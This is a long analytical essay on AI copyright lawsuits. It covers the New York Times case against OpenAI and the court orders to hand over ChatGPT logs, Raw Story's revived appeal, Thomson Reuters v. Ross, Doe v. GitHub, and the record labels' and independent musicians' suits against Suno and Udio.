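The US government's brief supporting OpenAI appears to be the government's first in the lawsuits over AI training, and it has only advisory weight, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). Still, public officials are supposed to help people too scattered to sue get a hearing. Here, officials thought OpenAI's success served the public interest, so the federal government, the most experienced litigant in the federal courts, sided with a company that already had excellent lawyers.

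Money does not explain all of OpenAI's support. On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs in favour of fair use. One came from the investment firm Khosla Ventures, but others came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Authors Alliance, and a group that included the American Council of the Blind and two library associations. Libraries and blind readers have long relied on broad fair use. OpenAI chose the excerpts, and Rijo notes that OpenAI mentioned no brief on the publishers' side.

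It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and asked to file a brief supporting neither party. Wikimedia thinks training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. A ruling like that would let publishers charge for current news while leaving developers free to train on old articles.

### Paying to sue, or being paid not to

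The Times had spent $36.7 million on lawsuits over generative AI by the end of September 2026, including $3.8 million in the last three months, according to company earnings reports cited in Owen (2026), *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*. In June its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, gave a lower figure of $20 million in Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026), but the earnings reports are more reliable.

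The lawyers for the whole class of authors in the Anthropic case valued their time at $27.1 million. The Times has spent more than that on its own claims against OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity, and has no judgment yet. It can afford to, since PPC Land reports that it spent close to $2 billion on journalism in a year, and its lawsuits since 2024 have cost less than 2% of that. Axios observes that few news companies have the resources for such a case.

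Smaller plaintiffs benefit from the Times' spending because the publishers demand evidence jointly. The Center for Investigative Reporting, for example, can use material that the Times' lawyers fought to obtain. This fits Olson's prediction much better than the Anthropic case did.

Many large publishers signed licences or partnerships with OpenAI instead of suing. OpenAI lists the Associated Press and the German group Axel Springer among its partners in 2023. More than 20 publications followed in 2024, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast, Hearst, News Corp, Vox Media and Axios. The first deals came before the Times sued, so litigation did not create this market. Still, a publisher that could credibly threaten to sue presumably had more bargaining power. OpenAI had been negotiating with the Times as well, and says it learned of the lawsuit by reading the Times.

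OpenAI does not say what it pays. It says it also works with small newsrooms, but its most detailed recent example is a programme that offers regional publishers in Ukraine expertise, tools and practical support. That support may be useful to newsrooms at war, but it is not payment for their articles.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2024 the publishers asked OpenAI for logs of chats related to their content. OpenAI stores old chats in compressed form and must decompress them before searching them, so the two sides began to discuss a sample. Meanwhile OpenAI kept deleting chats as usual, including those users had asked it to delete, and the publishers complained that evidence was disappearing.

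At a hearing in January 2025, Wang described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get past the Times' paywall, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to erase the chats. If people like this delete more of their chats than others do, a sample of the surviving chats will understate the copying. She asked OpenAI whether it was unable or unwilling to keep the deleted data, and OpenAI did not answer for months.

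On 13 May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside, until further notice, all the ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that it already had tens of billions of conversations and that the few it deleted could hardly matter. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused on 16 May because OpenAI had not shown that the deleted chats resembled the ones it kept. She left it free to renew the request and told the parties to look for ways to limit the order. At a hearing on 27 May she said that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

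Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may have been, but people also delete chats about an illness or a divorce, and none of those people were in court to explain their reasons.

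A few users tried to join the case. The first filed a request on behalf of his company, and Wang denied it because a company must have a lawyer file for it, Slashdot reports. The second, Aidan Hunt, used ChatGPT "from time to time" and sometimes gave it highly sensitive personal and commercial information. He argued that Wang had created a "nationwide mass surveillance program" affecting every ChatGPT user, and that nobody had warned users that OpenAI was now keeping their deleted chats. Wang denied his request in a fuller order and rejected the claim that she had created such a program, according to *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*. TechRadar's *New judge's ruling makes OpenAI keeping a record of all your ChatGPT* describes Hunt's motion as one of several from users.

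Federal courts do not readily let outsiders join a lawsuit. An outsider who claims a right to join must have an interest in the dispute that the existing parties do not adequately represent. This was hard for the users to show because OpenAI was already objecting on privacy grounds. The users also could not have hired a lawyer for a share of the winnings, because a successful objection would have kept their chats private but brought in no money.

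OpenAI says that it eventually got out of the duty to keep deleted chats and restored its users' control over them.

### Twenty million conversations

The parties separately disputed how many chats to sample. In May 2025 the publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion. OpenAI offered 20 million. In July the publishers asked Wang for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's figure but kept the right to seek more. In August they picked the chats from a list, and OpenAI began to unpack them and remove names and other identifying details.

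In October the publishers wanted the whole sample, but OpenAI offered to run search terms and hand over only the chats that concerned the publishers' articles. The publishers accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement, while OpenAI said the two sides had never discussed the point. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats.

OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the publishers' claim that ChatGPT copies their articles in its answers. The figure came from the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI said that millions of people would have their letters to partners or questions about immigration handed to strangers for the sake of those few.

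Removing names from the chats would not fully protect users. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

The argument is strong, but the percentage is relevant to only one of the questions in the case. To decide whether ChatGPT replaces newspapers, a court may need to know what share of its use involves news, and calculating that share requires the unrelated chats too. OpenAI had itself made ordinary use an issue by saying that normal users do not prompt ChatGPT as the Times did. Wang held that chats unconnected with the publishers' work could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence.

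She also found that three safeguards sufficiently protected users: cutting the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting what the parties may do with evidence through a standing court order. Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that she treated the users' privacy interests as "sincere", but as one factor among several.

Stein affirmed Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied mainly on a 2010 ruling, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which the appeals court in New York stopped a trial judge from ordering the disclosure of wiretapped calls without first limiting it to the relevant ones. Stein thought the privacy interests in that case were far greater, because the government had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally, while ChatGPT users had voluntarily given OpenAI their words. He also held that no rule required Wang to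 choose the least intrusive method. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That is the test for overturning a magistrate judge on such matters, so he did not have to say whether he would have struck the same balance.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That brought the total to 108 million. In July the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations accused OpenAI of still withholding evidence and asked for penalties, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

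### Who spoke for the users

OpenAI's lawyers, from three large firms, argued for users' privacy about as forcefully as anyone could have. They had read the publishers' requests and knew how the logs worked, which was not possible for Hunt. Their bargaining helped cut the first sample from 1.4 billion chats to 20 million. OpenAI also says it tightly controlled access to stop the Times from copying or printing chats irrelevant to the case.

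But OpenAI had its own reasons for keeping the logs from the publishers, since they might prove that ChatGPT copies articles. Its search-term proposal would have greatly reduced users' exposure, but OpenAI would have run the searches, and the publishers would have had difficulty checking whether it had missed anything. A judge may give less weight to a privacy argument from a party with so much to gain, which would leave users' privacy less protected.

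OpenAI was also badly placed to make some arguments. Stein relied on the fact that users hand over their chats voluntarily and that nobody questioned OpenAI's right to keep them. OpenAI could hardly argue that users' consent was weak, because its product depends on people trusting it with their chats. A lawyer acting only for users might well have questioned OpenAI's right to keep the chats. That lawyer might also have asked for notice to the people in the sample, or for an independent check of OpenAI's own de-identification tool.

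The Times had lawyers to protect its own staff's chats. According to OpenAI's brief, the newspaper claimed reporters' privilege, which protects journalists' confidential work, over the logs of a tool called ChatExplorer.

A decision made without users' input in one case can also affect users in the next. Wang faulted OpenAI for not explaining why she should not follow an order in music publishers' suit against Anthropic that required Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the court there never had to weigh the privacy of Anthropic's users. After these rulings, developers have to assume that a court may order them to produce chats in bulk, and Data Privacy + Security Insider advises businesses to plan for that possibility.

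OpenAI lost the dispute over the chat logs although it is richer than the publishers, so the ability to pay for litigation does not fully explain the outcome. The publishers won because discovery rules are generous to anyone with a live claim, and the users had none. The publishers still needed money to pursue the logs for two years, and the users needed a representative whom the court would hear.

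### Raw Story and AlterNet

Two small online publishers, Raw Story and AlterNet, were outside the case for most of this period. Together they have published more than 400,000 articles. They sued OpenAI in February 2024, and their only claim, under section 1202, was that OpenAI had removed authors' names, titles and other copyright information from thousands of articles before training ChatGPT on them. They did not need to have registered the articles to bring this claim, but they still needed standing.

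Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit on 7 November 2024 because she found no concrete injury, and she refused to let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). Within months Jed Rakoff, a judge in the same courthouse, reached the opposite conclusion on a nearly identical claim by The Intercept. He reasoned that the injury was of a kind copyright suits had long recognised (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). Stein then found that the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting had standing too.

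In 2025 Raw Story asked for permission to amend its complaint to match those the court had already allowed to proceed. The court refused, and Raw Story appealed that July.

Raw Story's case was dismissed while The Intercept's went ahead, largely because different judges heard them. Neither publisher is rich, so wealth doesn't explain the difference. Money matters more after a dismissal, because a publisher that loses on a threshold issue must pay for an appeal and wait without income from the claim. Raw Story and AlterNet took 25 months to undo their dismissal, and in that time the other plaintiffs obtained the chat logs and argued fair use.

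The appeals court ruled for the publishers on 4 December 2026 (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*), by a vote of 2–1 (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that OpenAI had plausibly made unauthorised copies of the articles while removing the copyright information. Unauthorised copying is a traditional copyright injury, so the publishers had standing. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because he thought the removal had not injured the publishers, who would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the information in place.

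The majority left "for another day" whether removing the information is an injury in itself. The answer could matter a good deal to owners who can show that their names disappeared but not that the defendant made a new copy in the process. The court sent the case back and told the trial judge to let the publishers amend their complaint. Raw Story (2026) called the decision a major victory for itself and for independent journalism, but acknowledged that the court had not ruled on the merits.

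Raw Story and AlterNet will find it hard to win on the merits, because section 1202 requires a link between the removal and infringement. If Stein holds that training is fair use, OpenAI can answer that there was no infringement to hide. The claim the two publishers spent two years saving may therefore depend on arguments that the Times has already made without them.

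## Two appeal rulings of September 2026: Westlaw against a startup, programmers against GitHub

Less than three months before the appeals court in New York revived Raw Story's suit, two other federal appeals courts ruled on what AI developers may do with other people's work. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected the main claim of a group of anonymous programmers against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. On 29 September the Third Circuit, based in Philadelphia, ruled for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, against the startup Ross Intelligence.

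The programmers were small copyright owners suing large developers, while Ross was a small developer sued by a large copyright owner. Both smaller parties lost, as Galanter might have predicted. But the judges' stated reasons had little to do with the parties' size, and money had most of its effect before the appeals began.

### How Ross used Westlaw's headnotes

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition run by IBM. They built a search engine that took a legal question in plain English and returned passages from judges' opinions. Those opinions are not under copyright, and Ross had about ten million of them. It still needed examples of good answers to train the software to recognize relevant passages.

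Westlaw's editors had in effect been producing such examples for decades. They write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it comes from. Anyone who turns a headnote into a question therefore already has the passage that answers it. Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with one question and four to six passages that the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

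Ross's users never saw a headnote. In its petition to the appeals court, ROSS Intelligence (2025) said it used 0.076% of the more than 28 million headnotes on Westlaw, or roughly 21,000.

Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, and it argued that Ross acted in bad faith by then going through LegalEase, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee (2026). Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross shut its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

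The case continued after Ross's product was gone. In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, decided that a jury should settle the fair use question. He changed his mind shortly before the trial, and in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters himself. Ross's own expert had said that 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the memo questions. Bibas compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could deny copying in 2,243 of them.

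### Why Ross lost

At the June 2026 hearing, Ross's lawyer told the appeals judges that Bibas's ruling called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution" (transcript, Third Circuit, 2026). Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair.

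American copyright law sets a low bar for originality. Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language, and Ross argued that what they write is not original, but Montgomery-Reeves found the necessary "creative spark" in it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that she misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to a form of words when there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. The worry is that there may be only a handful of short, accurate ways to say that a landlord must give notice before an eviction, so a company that owns several of them comes close to owning the point of law.

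The court's fair use ruling rested mainly on competition. Ross had used the headnotes to build a rival product, for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's. It ran advertisements comparing the two services, its executives hoped customers would switch from Westlaw, and some law firms did.

Bibas had reasoned the same way in 2025. He had also counted harm to a possible market in licences for AI training, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in its summary of the decision. Alsup and Chhabria, ruling in California a few months later, both refused to count lost training fees, so trial judges now disagree on a point worth a great deal of money to copyright owners.

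Ross told the court that its tool benefited the public by increasing access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). But its advertisements offered prices "in line with" Westlaw's, which suggests that its customers were mostly people who could already afford Westlaw. Ross also pointed the judges to a Justice Department statement on AI, but this did not win it the appeal. Thomson Reuters had replied that the statement did not support a fair use defence, Law360 reported.

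### Who has to live with the ruling

Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's software was "not a generative AI". It returned passages that judges had already written rather than creating new expression. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says the court went out of its way to make this point, and reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reach of the court's reasoning almost immediately.

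Both sides in the generative AI cases can use the distinction. A developer can say that a model that writes new text transforms its training material far more than a search engine does. A copyright owner can answer that Ross lost even though it showed its users nothing from Westlaw, so a chatbot that writes competing text should be in a worse position. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes their side in a post by Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

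The ruling binds federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Delaware matters because many companies incorporate there, and plaintiffs can generally sue a company in its home state. GitHub and several OpenAI companies are Delaware entities. Judge Stein in New York can disagree with the Third Circuit, but he has to address its ruling, the first appeals court decision on AI training and fair use.

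Ross has little left to lose, but the ruling will hurt people who want to build a specialised tool that does the same job as the material they train it on, such as a medical search engine trained on a publisher's summaries of clinical trials. Thomson Reuters is free to train such tools on its own headnotes, and has done so with WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw.

### The programmers' claim

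GitHub is the world's largest host of open-source software, whose authors publish the code for others to use. Open-source licences allow broad use but usually set conditions, most commonly that anyone who copies the code must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice.

GitHub and OpenAI trained a model on all the public code on GitHub to build Copilot, a paid service that writes code for programmers. In 2022 several programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI on behalf of everyone in their position. They said Copilot sometimes produced "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without the copyright notices.

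The programmers relied on section 1202, which forbids the removal of copyright information, rather than suing for infringement, probably for three reasons. American owners must register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few people register code that they give away. The licences also allow copying and ask only that the notice be kept, so the programmers objected to the missing notices, which section 1202 covers. Finally, an infringement claim would have made fair use central to the case from the start.

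Money was another reason to sue under section 1202. A programmer who gives code away will struggle to prove a financial loss, but a thousand missing notices would still be worth at least $2.5 million at the section's minimum of $2,500 each. Crusey (2025), in *Section 1202(b) and AI*, finds that plaintiffs had seldom used the section before the suits against AI developers.

Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the section 1202 claim in June 2024. He then let the programmers appeal immediately, because the legal question was open to serious disagreement, and paused the rest of the case.

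### Why the Ninth Circuit rejected it

The judges ruled that the programmers had standing to sue because they faced a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without credit.

The programmers lost over the meaning of "remove". Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, held that Copilot creates new code that never had a notice, rather than removing the notice from an existing copy. On this reading, someone who tears the title page out of a book may break the law, but someone who writes out a poem from memory without the poet's name does not, at least under this section of the statute.

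The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had filed a brief for the defendants. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) welcomes the decision but concedes that it has limits. A close match between Copilot's output and somebody's code can still be circumstantial evidence that a developer removed the notice. But a plaintiff has to bring facts that point to the removal, because a missing notice is not enough.

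Some proposals to narrow section 1202 would have left the programmers with more protection than the GitHub ruling did. Bersh (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, proposes making developers liable only for outputs that exactly match the training data. Under that test, a programmer whose code Copilot reproduced word for word might still have had a claim.

The judges refused to consider another theory, that the defendants had removed the notices when they prepared the code for training. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not made it clear enough to the court that they wanted to pursue it. The omission mattered because Raw Story and AlterNet make the same kind of claim about their articles, and theirs has been revived. Another programmer could still try this theory against Copilot, but would need evidence of how the companies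 processed the code, which plaintiffs usually get only after their claim has survived a motion to dismiss.

The suit began with more than a dozen claims, including fraud, negligence and breach of privacy law. Only two remain, both for breach of contract. These fit the programmers' complaint that the companies took the code and ignored its terms. But contract law has no equivalent of the $2,500 minimum, so the programmers again face the problem of proving how much a missing credit cost them. Even if they win, their lawyers' contingency fee may be small.

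### Money or doctrine

A richer company that did what Ross did would probably have lost too. Montgomery-Reeves's reasoning does not depend on how much money Ross had, and a large company that copied headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw would have been a greater competitive threat.

The same court had also ruled for a startup five months earlier. UpCodes, an online platform, had published building codes in which a standards organisation claimed copyright, and the judges decided that its copying was likely fair use, Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reported. Ross's lawyer asked the judges to follow that ruling. One difference between the cases is that building codes, unlike headnotes, become binding once a government adopts them.

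Doctrine explains the judgment but not what happened to Ross, which closed in 2021, four years before Bibas ruled against it and five years before the appeal. A victory in 2026 would have come too late to save the product. Thomson Reuters, represented by the large firm Kirkland & Ellis, was rid of a competitor before any judge had decided whether Ross had done anything wrong. The company is also the kind of litigant Galanter had in mind. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says it has often pushed copyright's limits and has even claimed rights in the page numbers of legal opinions.

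A lack of legal resources does not explain the GitHub result very well. The opinion lists 11 lawyers for the programmers and 15 for the three companies. Boies Schiller Flexner, the firm that represented the authors against Meta, argued the programmers' appeal. The programmers' lawyers failed to raise the training theory properly, either by mistake or perhaps through a choice that went wrong, and a bigger budget might not have prevented that.

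The programmers also had wealthy allies. The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance (a trade group for news publishers) and STM (an international association of scientific publishers) filed a joint brief supporting them. These groups wanted a broad reading of section 1202 for their own members and had no particular stake in open-source code. STM warned that text is especially vulnerable to alteration. In Galanter's terms, the groups were repeat players seeking a rule in a case that one-shotters had brought.

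That rule now applies to rich plaintiffs too. PayAuthors (2026) reported that Anthropic cited the ruling a day later against music publishers' section 1202 claim.

The plaintiffs' unequal resources included the legal rights they held when they went to court. Thomson Reuters had registered its copyright in Westlaw and could bring an ordinary infringement claim. The programmers had given their work away under licences that required only credit, and American law has no general right to be credited for code. The EFF and its ally Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had urged the court not to use section 1202 to create one.

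### Do strict copyright rules help the largest developers?

The EFF filed briefs in both appeals, supporting a defunct startup against Thomson Reuters and opposing anonymous programmers who were suing Microsoft. It took the same position in both, and that position reverses the usual picture of these cases.

The argument begins with fair use, under which courts have long allowed people to copy works to analyse, index or search them. The EFF thinks the same principle applies to training a statistical model. If courts decide otherwise, every developer will need licences for its training data. OpenAI and Google already pay for licences, in a market that the EFF has put at $2.5 billion, but a university laboratory or a company of ten people cannot afford them. A strict rule would therefore protect the largest developers from competitors and strengthen the large publishers that sell the licences.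 The EFF adds that the rule would do little for the people it is supposed to help, because a company that pays for a licence can still automate their jobs.

The same reasoning explains how a defeat for these programmers could be good for programmers in general. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), written for the EFF, called the ruling a big win for programmers. They write code that resembles other people's code every day, since there are only so many sensible ways to sort a list. If resemblance without a notice violated section 1202, each of them could face a minimum penalty of $2,500 for failing to credit a stranger. CCIA made a similar point about individuals who create or adapt digital content, although its members also have an interest in the result.

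Ross is good evidence for part of this. It copied a few thousand headnotes and closed, while Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books, paid $1.5 billion and stayed in business. But Ross closed because of the cost of defending itself while the law was unsettled, not the price of a licence, which Thomson Reuters would not sell it. A generous fair use rule would have saved Ross only if it had been clear enough in 2020 to discourage Thomson Reuters from suing.

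Creators reply that free use also moves money from them to the largest companies. Claims Journal reports that copyright owners in the generative AI cases say developers use their work to produce competing content that threatens their livelihoods. Copilot is an example. Microsoft owns GitHub and is a major investor in OpenAI, and customers pay a subscription for a tool that learned from code whose authors had asked only for their names to stay on it. Many open-source programmers find work through the reputation their code earns them, so the missing name may cost them income too. The EFF accepts that creators have a legitimate grievance. Its point about automation is probably right, but a fee can pay people for what a developer took even if it does not save their jobs.

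The strength of each argument depends on what keeps small developers out. The creators' reply is stronger for the largest chatbots. These need computing power that only a few companies can afford, so free training data would not let a company of ten people compete with OpenAI. The EFF's argument is strong for a specialised tool like Ross's, because good training examples are scarce and the computing is comparatively cheap.

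Unfortunately for small developers, the Third Circuit's reasoning is hardest on specialised tools. A legal search engine trained on headnotes has much the same purpose as the headnotes, so its maker will struggle to deny that the two compete. The developer of a general chatbot can say that its product does many things that no single book or newspaper does, and if a judge is not convinced, the developer can usually afford to settle.

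## Music and images: large and small owners with the same complaint

Ross and the GitHub programmers had different grievances against different opponents, so their defeats show little about how size alone affects a claim. Lawsuits over music and images allow a closer comparison. Record labels and independent musicians accuse the same two companies of copying recordings to train the same models. Film studios and illustrators are both suing Midjourney, whose software generates images from written descriptions.

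### Three labels and two song generators

Suno and Udio turn a short written request into a finished song with vocals and instruments. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both for training on recordings without permission. Suno acknowledged in court that its training data included nearly every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet, according to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). An independent musician whose songs were online can therefore assume Suno copied them too.

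Within eighteen months the majors had split:

| | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing | Settled and licensed, October 2025 |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Settled and licensed, November 2025 |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

Universal Music Group (2025) announced, without giving figures, that Udio would pay compensation and take licences for both recordings and songs. A new subscription service, planned for 2026, would be trained only on authorised music. Until then, Udio would keep users' creations inside a "walled garden" and add filtering and fingerprinting, which recognises recordings by their sound. Music Business Worldwide's *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere* reports that Udio also stopped users from downloading the songs they made.

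Warner's agreement with Udio also covers both recordings and songs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Its agreement with Suno was looser. AI Musicpreneur's *RIAA v. Suno* lists a commitment to a licensed model, artists' right to decide whether Suno may use their voice and likeness, and Suno's purchase of Songkick, Warner's concert-listings business. Suno kept downloads but limited them to paying customers. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno was training on licensed music by September 2026.

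Universal and Sony did not settle with Suno, and their licence talks reportedly stalled. Their original complaint named 560 recordings. Through discovery they gained access to Suno's training data, ran it through the fingerprinting service Audible Magic, and in May 2026 asked to add 61,026 more recordings. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, the legal maximum of $150,000 a work would expose Suno to $84 million for the original list and more than $9 billion for the additional works. Investors had valued the company at $5.4 billion.

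Suno's lawyers called this the "standard playbook of aggregate music rightsholders", in which they sue over a sample, spend years in discovery, then enlarge the list at the end. The description fits Galanter's account of repeat litigants, though the labels blamed the delay on Suno's refusal to hand over its data. On 18 August Judge Dennis Saylor in Boston refused the addition because it would delay the case, but pointed out that the labels could file a separate suit. A month later they did, over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Sony had already done the same in New York, where a judge stopped it from adding some 30,000 recordings to its case against Udio. Three weeks later it filed a new suit over 30,117, as Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* recounts. A plaintiff who had struggled to pay for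 one lawsuit would have found it much harder to respond to those refusals by filing another.

Saylor let the labels add a claim that Suno took its recordings from YouTube by "stream ripping", or saving a stream as a permanent file. They say Suno's tools got past a YouTube protection called a rolling cipher, in breach of section 1201 of the DMCA, which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) explains that the labels were keen to add this claim because Alsup had excused training on books but not the use of pirated copies. Proof of unlawful copying from YouTube could therefore help the labels even if a court thinks training is fair use.

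The second suit also tests how far a developer can protect itself by changing its training sources later. Suno says that it trained its newest model, v6, on licensed material, its users' creations and its own work, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026). Universal and Sony answer that v6 still draws indirectly on their recordings. If they are right, Suno cannot clear the new model just by buying a licence from Warner. On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. He has set a deadline of 22 June 2027, three years after the labels sued, for motions on that question, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

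The settlements are affecting the cases still in dispute. Sony argues that Udio's licences with Universal and Warner prove that a market for training rights exists and that Udio knows it needs permission, according to Complete Music Update (2026). Alsup and Chhabria rejected a similar argument, partly because it is circular, since an owner can always claim to have lost a fee for the copying. Judges may find it more persuasive once developers are paying such fees, and owners of any size could then use it.

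### Who shares the licence money

Universal says its artists and songwriters will earn money from the Udio licences. Music Connection, a trade magazine, reports that they may "opt in" and receive payment both for training and for what the model produces. The rates are not public, so artists cannot easily tell whether the offer is good. The published terms of the Warner–Suno deal give artists a narrower choice, which covers the use of their voice and likeness but not necessarily training on their recordings.

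In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, which represents session musicians who play on records for a fee, sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. The union relies on Article 21(a) of its agreement with the labels, which requires a label to notify the union and negotiate payment for the players for a "new use" of a recording.

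The labels respond that Article 21(a) contains no scale of payment for AI, so the union should raise the matter in contract talks and not in court (Houghton, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, 2026). Universal has said it wants to settle the question by negotiation, and Warner has said it is disappointed by the suit, according to Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026). But the labels have already licensed the recordings, so the union would be bargaining over something it can no longer withhold.

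The union also points out that the labels sued in 2024, citing harm to human creators, and then told some of those creators that they were owed nothing. Houghton says the labels keep all the proceeds. That is too strong if Universal pays the artists who opt in, but it matches the union's account of session players. In September Judge Edgardo Ramos in New York was considering the labels' request to dismiss the case. If he refuses, discovery may force the labels to reveal the licence terms and list the recordings they handed over.

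The musicians can bring this case only because earlier generations of players bargained for Article 21(a). A guitarist who recorded for a flat fee outside the union agreement has the same complaint but no such clause to enforce.

### Musicians without a label

Tony Justice, a country singer who releases records on his own label, sued Suno and Udio in June 2025, a year after the major labels did. He proposed to represent independent artists generally, and complained that the major labels' suits left those artists without a remedy. That October, other independent musicians sued both companies in Illinois, adding claims under the state's law on voiceprints and other biometric data.

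Other musicians can't get money from either suit unless a judge certifies a class, which is harder for music than for books. Alsup could rely on catalogues and ISBNs, but a recorded song normally carries two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, often held by different people. Independent musicians also register their work less reliably than labels do, so Alsup's registration test would exclude many of them.

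Finding the recordings is also difficult. Universal and Sony had well-kept catalogues, but still needed access to Suno's data and a fingerprinting service to compile their list. Lawyers for a class would have to do the same for thousands of people whose recordings nobody has gathered in one place. Free tools help a little. NPR describes a searchable collection of training datasets, compiled by the journalist Alex Reisner, in which the singer SZA and others have found their songs.

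The independents may also have to wait for the majors. Saylor has said that he could pause a parallel case until he rules on fair use, and he may not have the arguments before him until the summer of 2027. By then Universal and Sony will have gathered the evidence and chosen the legal theories. Independent musicians will benefit if the labels win, but they will have had no say in how the labels argued the case. If the labels settle before the ruling, the independents would get neither a precedent nor a payment.

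Musicians who have not registered their work may gain something from the labels' claim that Suno broke a digital lock to copy songs from YouTube. Section 1201 provides damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of breaking a lock, and courts generally do not require the owner to have registered the work. If the labels establish that YouTube's rolling cipher counts as a lock, a singer with no registrations could rely on the same point, provided that Suno took the singer's tracks in the same way.

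Udio's ban on downloads has already helped people outside the case, which is the clearest evidence in the music cases that a rich plaintiff's settlement can do so. Streaming services divide their subscription revenue among all the songs people play, so AI-generated songs reduce the share left for everyone else. The streaming service Deezer reported that AI-generated tracks made up 28% of its daily uploads around the time of the Universal settlement, and more than half by July 2026. Krystle Delgado, a lawyer and independent artist, told NPR that the money all comes from "the same pool". Songs that stay inside Udio take nothing from that pool. Universal won this rule for its own reasons, but it also benefits musicians without a label.

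Mid-sized owners are now also suing. In November 2026, groups that own rights to recordings by Elvis Presley and Eminem filed suits against Suno (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*).

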